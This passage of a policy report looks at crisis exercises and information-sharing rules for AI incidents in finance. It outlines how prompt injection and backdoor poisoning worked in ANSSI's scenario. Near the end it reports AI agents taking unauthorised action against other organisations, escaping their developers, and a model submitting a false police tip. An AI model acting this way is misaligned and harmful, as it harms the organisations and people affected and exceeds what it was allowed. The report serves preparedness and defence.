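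ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* summarises NERC's other main recommendations, which also concerned relations between organisations. NERC recommended that defence installations work with the industry on a shared understanding of how much reliable electricity they need. It also recommended that reliability coordinators, who monitor the grid across wide areas, communicate better with the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, where utility executives deal with the government. Otherwise, grid operators and executives could lose touch in a very large emergency.

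Communication has been a concern in at least three GridEx exercises. The 2021 tabletop scenario included a widespread loss of landlines and mobile phones, along with attacks that affected water and gas. Manny Cancel, who then led the electricity ISAC, told Utility Dive that the scenario tested how the electricity and telecoms industries depend on each other. Phone networks need power and the crews who restore power need phones, so if both fail in the same region, each industry may be waiting for the other.

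The 2023 exercise led to a recommendation on ways to keep voice and data links working, so the problem had not gone away. It also showed that the grid depends on energy markets, which are close to finance and help decide which power stations run and how much their owners earn. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reports a call for better arrangements for long disruptions to these markets. If a market stops for a week, engineers may be able to keep the power stations running, but somebody has to decide what the owners are owed, and some owners will need cash for fuel before that is decided.

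Executives who had taken part met again the following March and agreed on the recommendations, and Cancel said several companies had begun to act on them. The clearest change since then is in who can take part. MRO's *GridEx VIII New Tools, More Players and Options for Every Sized Utility* describes "GridEx-in-a-Box", a small version of the exercise for utilities with few staff. It has two short scenarios, one about physical security and one about cyber security, and a choice of ready-made injects. Another option is a set of slides with notes for a facilitator. According to SecurityWeek (2025), attendance rose by nearly half, partly because of new ways to participate.

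Banks could copy this idea directly. A small bank can't spare a team for a three-day exercise on AI, but four people could spend an afternoon working through a prepared scenario about a fraud model that has started to malfunction.

Banking and electricity exercises are built around one industry and invite participants from others. Cyber Storm, a series run by CISA, is broader. More than 2,000 people from federal, state and local government, private companies and other countries took part in Cyber Storm VIII in March 2022. They responded to a large, coordinated, simulated cyberattack on critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2023). They aimed to practise their own response plans and find opportunities to coordinate and share information.

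That breadth would suit an AI failure, because a large AI supplier has customers in every industry, and they would all want help from its engineers at once. But Cyber Storm VIII took place eight months before ChatGPT was released, so it could hardly have tested dependence on AI suppliers. It supports the case for inviting many industries but provides no direct evidence about AI.

### Which findings carry over to AI

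The most common weakness these exercises revealed is a dependence that the firm doesn't control and hasn't mapped. In Quantum Dawn VIII it was the undersea cable, and in GridEx it was the telephone network. The problem is probably worse for AI, because models are easier to replace than cables, whose routes are fixed and charted. A software company can change the model behind its product overnight without changing the product's name or the customer's contract, so a bank's list of dependencies may be wrong within months. SIFMA's advice to keep an up-to-date inventory of third and fourth parties is sound, but for AI the inventory would need to list the model and its version as well as the company.

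The British disagreement about when to suspend a service also seems likely to recur in an AI failure. It arose when firms doubted their own systems, as a bank would if it suspected its model had started making mistakes. Firms that disagreed during a visible attack would probably disagree more about a slight rise in blocked payments. They could narrow their differences by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify suspending a service, such as a certain error rate on a set of old payments.

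Planning for only 24 hours is dangerous when people have to take over from an AI model. In the Monday scenario, Bank C's old filter would hold 1,200 payments a day, and its reviewers could clear 480. The backlog would be 720 payments after one day and 3,600 after five. Even if the model then worked perfectly again, the reviewers would need another seven and a half days to clear the backlog, on the optimistic assumption that they don't get tired. A bank that tests the arrangement for one day would see a long queue and might still conclude that it had coped.

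A bank with a good older filter and plenty of reviewers wouldn't have this problem. The finding matters most where the model does far more work than the remaining staff could. Firms also save the most money by using AI there, and are most likely to have moved the staff who used to do the work to other jobs.

Contact lists and backup communications need little change for AI exercises. People need to know whom to ring whatever has failed, though AI adds some contacts, including the developer's incident team. GridEx participants had to plan for restoring power without telephones, and a crisis team that relies on AI assistants should similarly practise working without them for a few hours.

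Organisations also commonly appear to feel ready for crises they have not tested. In Quantum Dawn VIII, most participants felt ready for several crises at once, although most had not tested the hardest of them or did not know whether they had. Bank executives responded similarly in KPMG's survey about AI, though they answered different questions. Organisers of an AI exercise would be wise to ask for evidence, such as the date a bank last ran a full day's payments without its model.

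Other lessons don't apply well to AI failures. SIFMA recommends spreading staff and data centres over a wide area, which protects well against a hurricane but not against a bad model update. Unless the firm staggers its updates, a bad one can reach data centres in New Jersey and Texas in the same minute.

The exercises also gave participants little practice in detecting faults, because hurricanes, severed cables and offline suppliers are easy to notice. SIMEX 2018 came closer to the AI case, since firms had to decide whether to keep using systems they no longer trusted. But they were already responding to a cyberattack, so they had an obvious reason for distrust and a good idea of where to look for the cause.

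## Exercises about AI incidents, held and planned

Exercises about AI could give participants practice in noticing faults that aren't obvious, which exercises about hurricanes and severed cables don't give them. Organisers have held at least four AI exercises since 2024. An AI system went wrong in three of them, but apparently each time because somebody had attacked it. The exercises governments have announced for the coming year are also mostly about attackers.

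### The American exercises of 2024

CISA held its first AI exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with companies to plan for cyberattacks. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and foreign governments also sent people, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The exercise therefore included AI developers, which the organisers of bank exercises have rarely managed.

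The agency kept the scenario secret at the time but has since published its exercise scenarios. The June script contained two problems, a poisoned spam filter and a tampered open model. A spam filter learns from emails labelled as junk or harmless, so an attacker who adds wrongly labelled examples can teach it to let certain messages through. The filter's owner can retrain it once the bad examples are found. The open model is harder to deal with because its publisher may not know who has downloaded it and so can't contact them.

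The script divided the story into three modules. It brought the government players in late and deliberately told them nothing beforehand, so the companies had to decide when to call the government and then explain the incident to people who knew nothing about it. This design is simple and useful. In many tabletop exercises, everyone hears the facilitator describe the incident, so nobody finds out how much information is lost when an engineer describes it to an official over the phone.

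The exercise lasted four hours and had 50 or more participants, so each could have spoken for less than five minutes if they had shared the time equally. That is enough to learn who is responsible for what, and the organisers described similarly modest benefits. Clayton Romans of CISA told Axios that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said it also helped identify possible new threats. Participants thought that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. One likely reason is that the backup of a poisoned model may also be poisoned.

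In September 2024 CISA held a second exercise, about an AI incident in financial services. Participants included AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, and they tested a draft of the agency's playbook for AI incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The series concerned cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system, so this scenario presumably involved an attacker too. Even so, the exercise is the closest American precedent for a joint rehearsal of AI problems at banks.

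CISA used feedback from about 150 people across the two exercises to write the playbook, published in January 2025. The main lesson made public was that government and companies needed to work together more closely and share more information, which few people would have disputed beforehand. The agency's page on the series gives the objectives but no findings, so a bank that didn't take part can't learn from it how long the companies waited before calling the government, or what the officials misunderstood when they did. SIFMA's after-action reports on Quantum Dawn are much more useful to outsiders because they include poll results and identify specific weaknesses.

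It isn't clear how much American agencies still rely on the playbook. CISA has moved the press release that announced it to an archive for information that "may not reflect current policy or programs", though that doesn't mean the agency has withdrawn the playbook itself. A firm that put the 2024 contacts and procedures into its crisis plan should check that they still work.

### What counts as an AI incident

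The two American texts also define their subject differently, in a way that matters for failures nobody intended. The June 2024 script covered incidents that jeopardise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three classic aims of computer security. These mean keeping information secret, keeping it correct and keeping the system running. The January 2025 playbook kept the three aims but added that the incident must jeopardise them "without lawful authority". It also excluded AI safety, which is roughly the study of harm from AI systems that behave badly without anybody breaking into them.

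Suppose ten banks rent the same fraud model and each sends 40,000 payments a day. The model normally holds back one legitimate payment in 200. Then the supplier installs a poorly tested update, and the model starts holding back one in 20. Each bank now holds 2,000 legitimate payments a day instead of 200, and the ten together hold 20,000.

This would fit the June definition, at least if "integrity" means that people can rely on the system's output. It would probably not fit the playbook's definition, because the banks' contracts allow the supplier to install the update and nobody broke in. If a contractor had installed the same file without permission, the same 20,000 payments would be stuck, but the incident would qualify.

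| Event | Script of June 2024 | Playbook of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons the data that trains a bank's filter | Covered | Covered |
| A supplier installs a bad update by mistake | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| A government lawfully orders a developer to cut off foreign customers | Covered, since the customers lose the system | Not covered |
| Trading agents that all work as intended sell at the same moment | Not covered | Not covered |

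The third case resembles what happened to Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

A cybersecurity agency has good reasons to count only attacks as incidents. Its staff know how to trace intruders, but they may have little to offer a supplier that has made a mistake in its own software. A wider definition could also bring them too many reports of minor errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Under the narrower definition, banks could still contact one another about a faulty update.

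The banks in the example don't know on Monday evening whether the cause is a mistake or an attack. If they wait for evidence of a break-in before using the playbook, they lose the hours when sharing information would help most. If they use it straight away and the cause turns out to be a mistake, they may have to switch to another arrangement halfway through the incident. It would be more practical to start the process when certain symptoms appear, such as the same model going wrong at several firms, and to establish the cause later. Neither of the American exercises is known to have tested a change of arrangements partway through an incident.

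### Deepfakes and a false alarm at an airport

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing centre, brought security staff from financial institutions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa into one room, apparently in 2024, and asked them to defend their institution against an attack using deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images made with AI. In the scenario, attackers used them to spread lies or cause a panic in the markets. An article published by UK Finance raises the question of what would happen if such a campaign set off a bank run like the one that had brought down a large American bank the year before.

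The teams examined how AI could damage market activity and public confidence, and how incident responders should work with the affected business departments and the firm's spokespeople. The recommendations included more staff training, a communication plan for customers, and standing contacts with social media companies, regulators and governments. According to the article, tools for detecting deepfakes lag behind the tools for making them. A bank therefore can't count on proving within the hour that a video of its chief executive is false, and needs something to tell customers in the meantime.

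One way to judge how much an exercise teaches about AI is to replace the AI with a person and see which decisions change. Few would change here. A skilled telephone impersonator or a forged letter would have left the banks with much the same problem of calming customers before anyone could establish the truth. AI makes such attacks cheaper, and so more likely to hit several banks in a week, which is a good reason to rehearse. But the lessons are mostly about rumours, and would be of some use in a model failure because customers who can't get at their money will start rumours even without an attacker.

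Nothing in the French scenario could happen without AI. It is also the public scenario closest to a failure that spreads from a shared AI supplier. France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) wrote it for an exercise on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. ANSSI's *AI & CYBER* (2025), a briefing for facilitators that players were not allowed to see, explains the plot.

One fictional company supplies AI to many customers, including an open model for office work such as summarising emails and searching documents. Researchers have just published a flaw in this model, and opportunistic attackers use the flaw to steal confidential information from several companies, including a financial firm. They do this by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. For instance, an assistant asked to summarise an email might follow an instruction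 in the email to send out other documents.

The same supplier also sells its own specialised models, and here the attacker is a state. It gets into the supplier's systems with a deceptive email, moves through them, and poisons the data used to train a video surveillance model. This creates a backdoor, so the model works normally until a particular symbol appears in front of a camera and then behaves erratically. When the attackers show the symbol to a camera at an airport that has installed the model, false alarms build up until the airport evacuates.

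ANSSI put a supplier and customers from two industries into one scenario, each with different symptoms. The financial firm finds its secrets online, while the airport gets false alarms. Players at the two companies would have no obvious reason to speak to each other, and only the supplier is in touch with both.

This is not strictly a common-cause failure, though, because there are two attackers and two different models, and repairing the office assistant would not help the airport. That arguably makes the scenario harder, since players who discover that both victims have the same supplier will be tempted to look for a single explanation. It is less useful as practice for the bad update, where a single explanation does account for all the failures and is hard to see. The failures are also dramatic, and an evacuation gets people's attention in a way that a slow rise in held payments does not.

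### The British argument about AI stress tests

British regulators and Parliament have argued openly about AI exercises. In a January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of England and other authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance.

Breeden rejected the accusation in a letter in April. She wrote that the Bank agreed stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable tools for understanding AI, and had said so a year earlier. She had discussed the idea herself in a speech in October 2024. Besides the cyber tests and the simulated trading agents, she described an analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, which would help the Bank's wider stress tests cover a broad range of outcomes.

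The committee wanted firms to be ready for market shocks driven by AI, and this work doesn't quite meet that aim. The economic analysis is work for the Bank's own staff, the cyber tests rehearse attacks, and the traders in the simulations are programs. None of the three would require a bank's treasurer to decide within hours how to respond to a market that AI agents have just sent into a spiral.

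The Bank's best reason for going slowly is that firms had not yet adopted enough advanced AI for there to be much to test. If a regulator asks fifty firms how their trading agents would behave in a crash, and most of them have no trading agents, most of the answers will be guesses. Firms also have a limited number of people who can take part in such tests, and a cloud failure is a danger they already face.

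The argument for the committee's position is that these exercises take a long time. The Bank's first system-wide exploratory scenario ran for 17 months. A second is under way on private markets (loans to and investments in companies not listed on public exchanges) and is due to finish in 2027. If a third started in the middle of that year and took as long as the first, its results would come at the end of 2028. Firms could give their AI agents much more authority by then. A regulator that waits for widespread adoption before starting an exercise will probably publish its findings a year or two after they were needed. It could shorten the exercise, or start with a tabletop exercise that takes an afternoon.

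The third exercise may be about AI after all. Turmoil caused by AI is among the options, according to an anonymous source in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October. A second source said the Bank had decided nothing, and a third said there were other candidates. "Turmoil" could also mean several things, since officials worry about herding by trading agents, weak cyber defences and a bubble in the shares of AI companies.

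Unlike the other exercises in this section, the private markets exercise treats AI as an investment that loses money. Its scenario is a deep global recession in which AI companies fall in value and the development of the technology is held back. A bank could do very well in this exercise without knowing how to respond if its own fraud model failed.

#### What the authorities have planned

The frontier AI scenario in the Bank's 2027 stress test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to incidents and restore their services, according to Business Quarter. AI will again be mainly the attacker's tool. In the regulators' survey, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

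The scenario's writers will have to guess what attackers will be able to do by the time firms take part. If the AI test takes as long as the current one on cloud failure, the public will see its results in 2028, and a scenario that specifies what an AI attacker can do may look dated by then. Specifying the damage instead, such as the loss of two payment systems within ten minutes, should keep the scenario relevant for longer.

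Before that, the British financial authorities plan to hold their own exercise in December 2026. It will examine how they would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. It complements SIMEX 26, the industry's October simulation of a cloud failure, by testing the authorities themselves.

The authorities need this practice. Suppose attackers use the same AI tool to hit a retail bank, an insurer and a clearing house on one morning, and the government has enough specialists to help only two of them. The FCA may worry most about the retail bank's customers, who can't pay for food, while the Bank of England may want the clearing house restored first because hundreds of firms depend on it. Each would be right, given its own responsibilities. In the Danish test, both the authorities and the firms struggled to do their own work while coordinating with others,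 even though the scenario had only one attack.

An exercise for authorities is limited because its organisers have to invent what the firms and AI suppliers are doing. If they assume that a bank tells its regulators promptly and accurately what happened, the officials will practise with better information than they would have in a real incident. CISA's method of bringing officials in late and uninformed would help here too.

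### The G7's plans

The G7 countries have begun to rehearse together for cyberattacks that cross borders, as AI attacks and the loss of an AI supplier easily can. The G7 Cyber Expert Group finished a cross-border coordination exercise on 18 May 2026, which the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) presents as part of the group's work to strengthen the financial sector's cyber resilience. The scenario was a large cyberattack across the G7 countries, and nothing in the public descriptions suggests that AI played a part in it.

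At the end of their June summit, the G7 leaders tasked finance ministers and central bank governors with examining AI's opportunities and risks in finance, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). The leaders also wanted regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about frontier models.

At the end of August Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20 finance ministers, this time as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks that could spread across borders. He called on financial institutions to make sure they could respond and recover, and that their critical suppliers were resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also urged the financial industry and its technology suppliers to prepare for harsher scenarios, in which several firms are in trouble at once or a shared technology breaks down,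 according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). This comes closer to describing a common-cause failure than most official statements do, because a shared technology can break down without an attacker.

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told journalists on 16 October that the G7 finance ministers had approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, which their deputies had discussed earlier. The ministers and the G7 central bank governors had met in Bangkok the day before. The exercises will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how financial authorities could respond. Private financial institutions may take part, depending on the scenario. An official at the Japanese finance ministry said the G7 would use the results to check existing procedures and revise its crisis handbooks. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) relays these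 details from Reuters.

The communiqué from France, which holds the G7 presidency, is vaguer. It says that the ministers discussed how frontier models affect cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". A report by the Italian news agency Radiocor, *G7*, therefore treats it as only a partial confirmation of the plan. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) says that the ministers signed off on the exercises, but the firm commitment comes from Katayama's remarks, not the communiqué. Officials had announced no date when EconoTimes published *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

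Colliander mentions two developments that make the focus on attacks understandable. The International Monetary Fund had warned that same week that in over 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers barely had time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points in a year. Hackers had also stolen the personal data of at least 140,000 people in a wave of attacks on large South Korean banks, reportedly using advanced AI tools.

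Even so, the G7 is unusually well placed to rehearse the loss of an AI service because of a government order. When the American government's export directive led Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, no bank could have solved the problem with better engineering, and no national regulator outside the United States could have reversed the order. A G7 exercise would bring together the government that might give such an order and those whose banks would lose the service. In a tabletop exercise, they could discuss how much notice the others would get and whether payment systems could have a few weeks' grace. This would cost very little, though the American delegation might find it uncomfortable.

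### What nobody has rehearsed in public

The table sorts these exercises by the role AI played or will play, and adds three exercises on other subjects for comparison. Some organisers keep their scenarios secret, so the table may be missing some AI exercises.

| Exercise | Date | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's first tabletop exercise | June 2024 | Component that fails, because of an attack |
| CISA's second tabletop exercise | September 2024 | Component that fails, presumably because of an attack |
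| FS-ISAC's deepfake exercise | Apparently 2024 | Attacker's tool |
| ANSSI's exercise in Paris | February 2025 | Component that fails, because of attacks |
| Quantum Dawn VIII | November 2025 | Attacker's and responder's tool, but only in a panel discussion |
| G7 cross-border exercise | May 2026 | None made public |
| SIMEX 26 | October 2026 | None made public; a cloud provider fails |
| British authorities' exercise | Planned for December 2026 | Probably the attacker's tool |
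| Bank of England's stress test | Planned for 2027 | Mainly the attacker's tool |
| G7 tabletop exercises | No date yet | Attacker's tool |

Nobody appears to have rehearsed the simplest case, in which a supplier's mistake, with no attacker involved, causes a model that many firms share to fail. Three exercises come close, and much of what they practised would still apply, such as finding the right person at the supplier. But players who know they are in a cybersecurity exercise will look for an intruder who doesn't exist in an accidental failure.

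Of the three roles AI can play in an exercise, the responder's tool has had the least attention. Quantum Dawn's panel warned against relying on AI too heavily, but a warning doesn't give responders practice. This lack of practice will matter more if the Bank of England's 2027 scenario leads firms to buy AI defences against AI attackers, because each purchase adds another tool that might fail during a crisis. An organiser could combine two roles at little expense by letting the attack succeed and then taking away the model that the defenders use to investigate it.

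Herding by AI agents has been studied in computer simulations but not in an exercise. No public exercise shows a developer rehearsing the failure of its own model with a group of its customers. OpenAI and Microsoft took part in CISA's June exercise, but a four-hour discussion among more than 50 people can't show how either company would divide its engineers among hundreds of callers.

The newest gap concerns AI systems that attack without anyone intending it. Martin notes that security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have all led to advanced models taking unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. The Bank of England wrote in November that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Such an agent is neither a component that the victim uses nor a criminal's tool. When OpenAI's agent broke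 into Hugging Face in July, the organisation behind the attack was a well-known company that could be contacted and had every reason to stop it.

When an AI agent escapes from its developer and attacks another organisation, the victim could ask the developer to stop it, an option that ordinary cyber exercises don't include. The victim would first need to know whose agent it was, and the developer may not know that its agent has escaped. The developer may also hold a complete record of what the agent did, which would save the victim weeks of investigation, although the developer's lawyers may hesitate to hand over evidence against their own company. An exercise could give the victim's security team a few traces of the intrusion and measure how long the team takes to reach someone who can switch the agent off.

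## Sharing information during an AI incident

A bank with a faulty model can see its own symptoms, but other organisations often hold the evidence that would explain them. In the Monday scenario, the best clue is that Bank F's figures are normal under the old version. Bank F has no reason to announce this, so another bank has to ask, which means admitting to a competitor that it may have a problem.

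Firms limit how far such admissions travel with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that the sender puts on a message:

- TLP:RED is for the people who receive the message and nobody else.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows the recipient to tell clients who need the information to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN is for a wider community, such as all the members of an ISAC, but not for the public.
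- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

People follow the labels because they want to keep receiving warnings. The labels have no legal force, so a court can still order a bank to hand over a message marked RED.

### The route of one warning

Suppose an analyst at Bank C notices on Wednesday morning that the fraud model held a quarter more payments than usual on Tuesday. The table shows how the analyst's suspicion could be shared outside the bank. The labels are suggestions, and a real bank might contact the four recipients in a different order.

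| Recipient | What Bank C sends | Label | What delays it | What Bank C fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank F, a rival | A question by phone: are your held payments up, and which version do you run? | RED | The analyst knows nobody at Bank F and wants a lawyer's permission to ring | Bank F may decide that Bank C's fraud controls are weak, or tell a customer |
| The model provider | The version, the settings and ten payments that the model wrongly held | AMBER, with written permission to warn other customers | Staff have to remove customers' details, and the provider's support desk blames Bank C's settings | Exposing customers, and showing criminals how its checks work |
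| The ISAC | Three lines without the bank's name: the version, the symptom and when it began | GREEN | The ISAC's analysts want a second report before they alert every member | Raising a false alarm, or rivals guessing who sent it |
| The regulator | The fullest account: customers affected, payments that may be late, what the bank will do | AMBER+STRICT | Managers wait until the problem is serious enough that they have to report it | Enforcement, and questions about why it relied on a model it did not understand |

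The analyst will probably find it easier to make the first call under RED, but then the person at Bank F can't tell the colleagues who run the model there. Only the sender can relax a label, so before they hang up, the two should agree what Bank F may repeat. SIFMA's 2023 exercise showed that staff often rang a peer first, so many warnings will start with a call like this and will reach a bank late if its staff have no such contacts.

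The label on Bank C's message to the provider needs some care because the protocol defines a client as someone who receives cybersecurity services from the recipient. A bank that rents a fraud model may not fit that definition, so a cautious lawyer at the provider could conclude that the provider must not tell Banks A, B and D about Bank C's report. Bank C can prevent this by adding one sentence that allows the provider to describe the symptom to every customer on the new version.

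The provider also has reasons to hesitate, because an early warning may prove unnecessary, and if it proves right, customers may use it to support a claim for compensation. But the provider has the list of customers, so it may be the only organisation that can reach everyone affected. Bank C does not know that a grid operator uses the same model. The financial ISAC serves finance, and the grid operator in the scenario belongs to a different ISAC.

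Legal deadlines for telling the regulator are of limited help, because they start only once a firm recognises that it has an incident. An American bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of deciding that an incident is serious enough to report. Under the EU's DORA, a financial firm must do so within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If a bank thinks it is seeing a busy payday, neither deadline has started. An informal call on Wednesday would be more useful, because the regulator could ask all six banks the same question that afternoon.

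### What an AI incident report needs

A bank that receives the digital fingerprint of a malicious file can search its systems for that file within minutes. There is no such fingerprint for a model's mistake. The recipient has to reproduce the mistake or look for similar ones, and needs more information to do so:

- the model and its exact version, not only the name of the product
- the configuration, meaning the instructions the bank gave the model, the documents and tools it connected, and what the model may do without a person's approval
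- example inputs and outputs, with the output the bank expected and how often the error recurs when staff repeat the same input
- the time of the last known good behaviour, which is the last time somebody checked the model and found it working properly
- the downstream users, meaning the people and systems that acted on the output.

The last known good time, when the model was last confirmed to be working properly, determines how much work the recovery will take. A bank that tests its model every Monday has at most a week of doubtful decisions to review, while one that tests quarterly may have thirteen weeks of them, even if complaints only began yesterday.

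Example inputs are the hardest item to share, because removing private details can also remove whatever triggers the fault. In the Monday scenario, the new version misreads dates that appear next to a long contract number. If Bank C's privacy team replaces the contract number with a row of crosses, the provider's engineers may run the example, see the model read the date correctly and close the case. The team should instead use an invented number of the same length, then run the altered example to check that the model still misreads the date.

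The checklists in CISA's January 2025 playbook cover some of this information. They include prompts for how a firm noticed the incident, which AI systems and users were involved, and what technical evidence it has. This fits one purpose of the two 2024 exercises behind the playbook, which was to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. A firm that adapts the checklists for a malfunction can drop the questions about the attacker, but it should add separate lines for the system's configuration and the last time the system was known to be working correctly, if they don't already have them.

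The playbook also has a route for unattributed sharing, so that others can receive a warning without learning which firm it came from. This addresses firms' fear for their reputation, but it works less well in a small group. If a warning includes the detail that the bank waits a week before installing updates, the other five banks will recognise Bank F. Recipients also can't question the source directly, so whoever passes on the warning has to relay questions and answers. An exercise could test how long it takes to get an answer this way.

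### The American law and its expiry date

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA) addresses several of the fears in the table. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the federal government and each other. If a company follows the Act's rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat, the Act protects it from lawsuits over sharing them.

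Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists further safeguards for information shared with the government. The public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request, and a company doesn't lose legal privilege by sharing it. Regulators also may not use it to take action against the company's lawful activities, though this protection is narrower than immunity. The American Public Power Association notes that the Act covers public power utilities as well as private firms and includes an antitrust exemption.

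All of this depends on what the message contains. An indicator has to describe some aspect of a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. A threat is an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a computer system or its data. The provider in the Monday scenario was authorised to install its update and nobody was trying to harm anything, so a message reporting that the new version misreads dates is probably not an indicator.

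However, the definition of an indicator also covers anomalous activity that appears to show a security vulnerability. On Wednesday, when Bank C can't rule out that somebody has tampered with the model, it can reasonably claim protection for its warning. By Friday afternoon the provider may have established that it made a mistake, and Bank C would then have a much weaker claim for a message with the same figures. This is only one reading of the Act, and a bank's lawyers might disagree.

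The lack of protection would not make the Friday message unlawful, but Bank C would have to rely on its contracts and on ordinary law if somebody sued. The practical danger is delay, since a lawyer who could approve a standard threat warning in ten minutes may want a day to think about an unusual one. Organisers can measure this delay by including the firms' real lawyers in the exercise and timing them.

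The Act was in force on 8 December 2026, but was due to expire on the 11th. It first expired on 30 September 2025, after its original ten years. Congress revived it in November 2025 until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and renewed it on 3 February until 30 September. The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but left the 2015 definitions unchanged. Another stopgap measure extended the Act to 11 December. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that a House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend it once more.

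Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026). Paul will give up the chair when the Democrats take over the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

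Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that repeated short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act, even while it is in force. After the 2025 lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised companies to keep reviewing how they share information. An exercise could simulate a lapse at almost no expense. In one inject, organisers would tell the legal departments that the Act had lapsed at midnight, and observers would count how many warnings stopped.

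### The EU's rules and a British forum

Article 45 of DORA allows EU financial firms to exchange information about cyber threats. They must do so within trusted communities, under arrangements that protect business secrets and personal data and respect competition rules. Each firm must also tell its supervisor when it joins or leaves an arrangement.

DORA suits a plain malfunction better than the American Act does, because its definition of a cyber threat does not require an attacker. The definition covers any potential event that could damage or disrupt computer systems or harm their users, which seems to include a bad model update. Article 45 permits firms to share information, but it does not give them immunity from lawsuits. A European bank might therefore be more confident than an American one that it may send the Friday message, yet less sure whether it could be sued if the message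 turns out to be wrong.

The trusted communities consist of financial firms, so an AI developer is not automatically a member. Under DORA, an arrangement may set out how technology suppliers and public authorities take part. The firms need to agree the terms of a developer's membership before an incident, because they will not want to negotiate them while a backlog of payments is growing.

Britain has a newer forum with a different purpose. In July 2026 the Bank of England began bringing together the systemically important banks, building societies and market infrastructures of UK-headquartered groups to share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part, according to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026). The Bank publishes the forum's general findings, mainly for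 specialists in cyber security and AI. It stresses that these create no new regulatory expectations and accepts that some will go out of date.

The forum may help firms prepare, for instance by showing them how others check the output of an AI tool that looks for software flaws. It is not designed as an emergency line for a bank whose fraud model has gone wrong. The Bank's list of members does not include AI developers, smaller banks or the British branches of foreign banks. In an incident, the forum may help most by having already introduced the right people at the largest firms to each other, so the analyst at Bank C would know somebody to ring at Bank F.

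### When only the developer can know

In the Monday scenario, the customers have symptoms they could notice. In a 2026 case, the affected organisation had no reason to look for a problem. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen webpages. One of the sites was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open murder cases, and the model submitted a false tip.

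Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the incident. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing somebody "matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

The police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic in fact notified them 81 days after the tip was submitted, closer to three months.

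The harm was slight, and the incident involved one false message to one organisation, not a failure across a sector. But although the police had the evidence from the first day, nothing in their records indicated that an AI model had written the message. A bank could be in the same position if a developer's agent sent it a false invoice or complaint. Unless the developer keeps good logs and reads them, the bank may never find out that an AI sent it.

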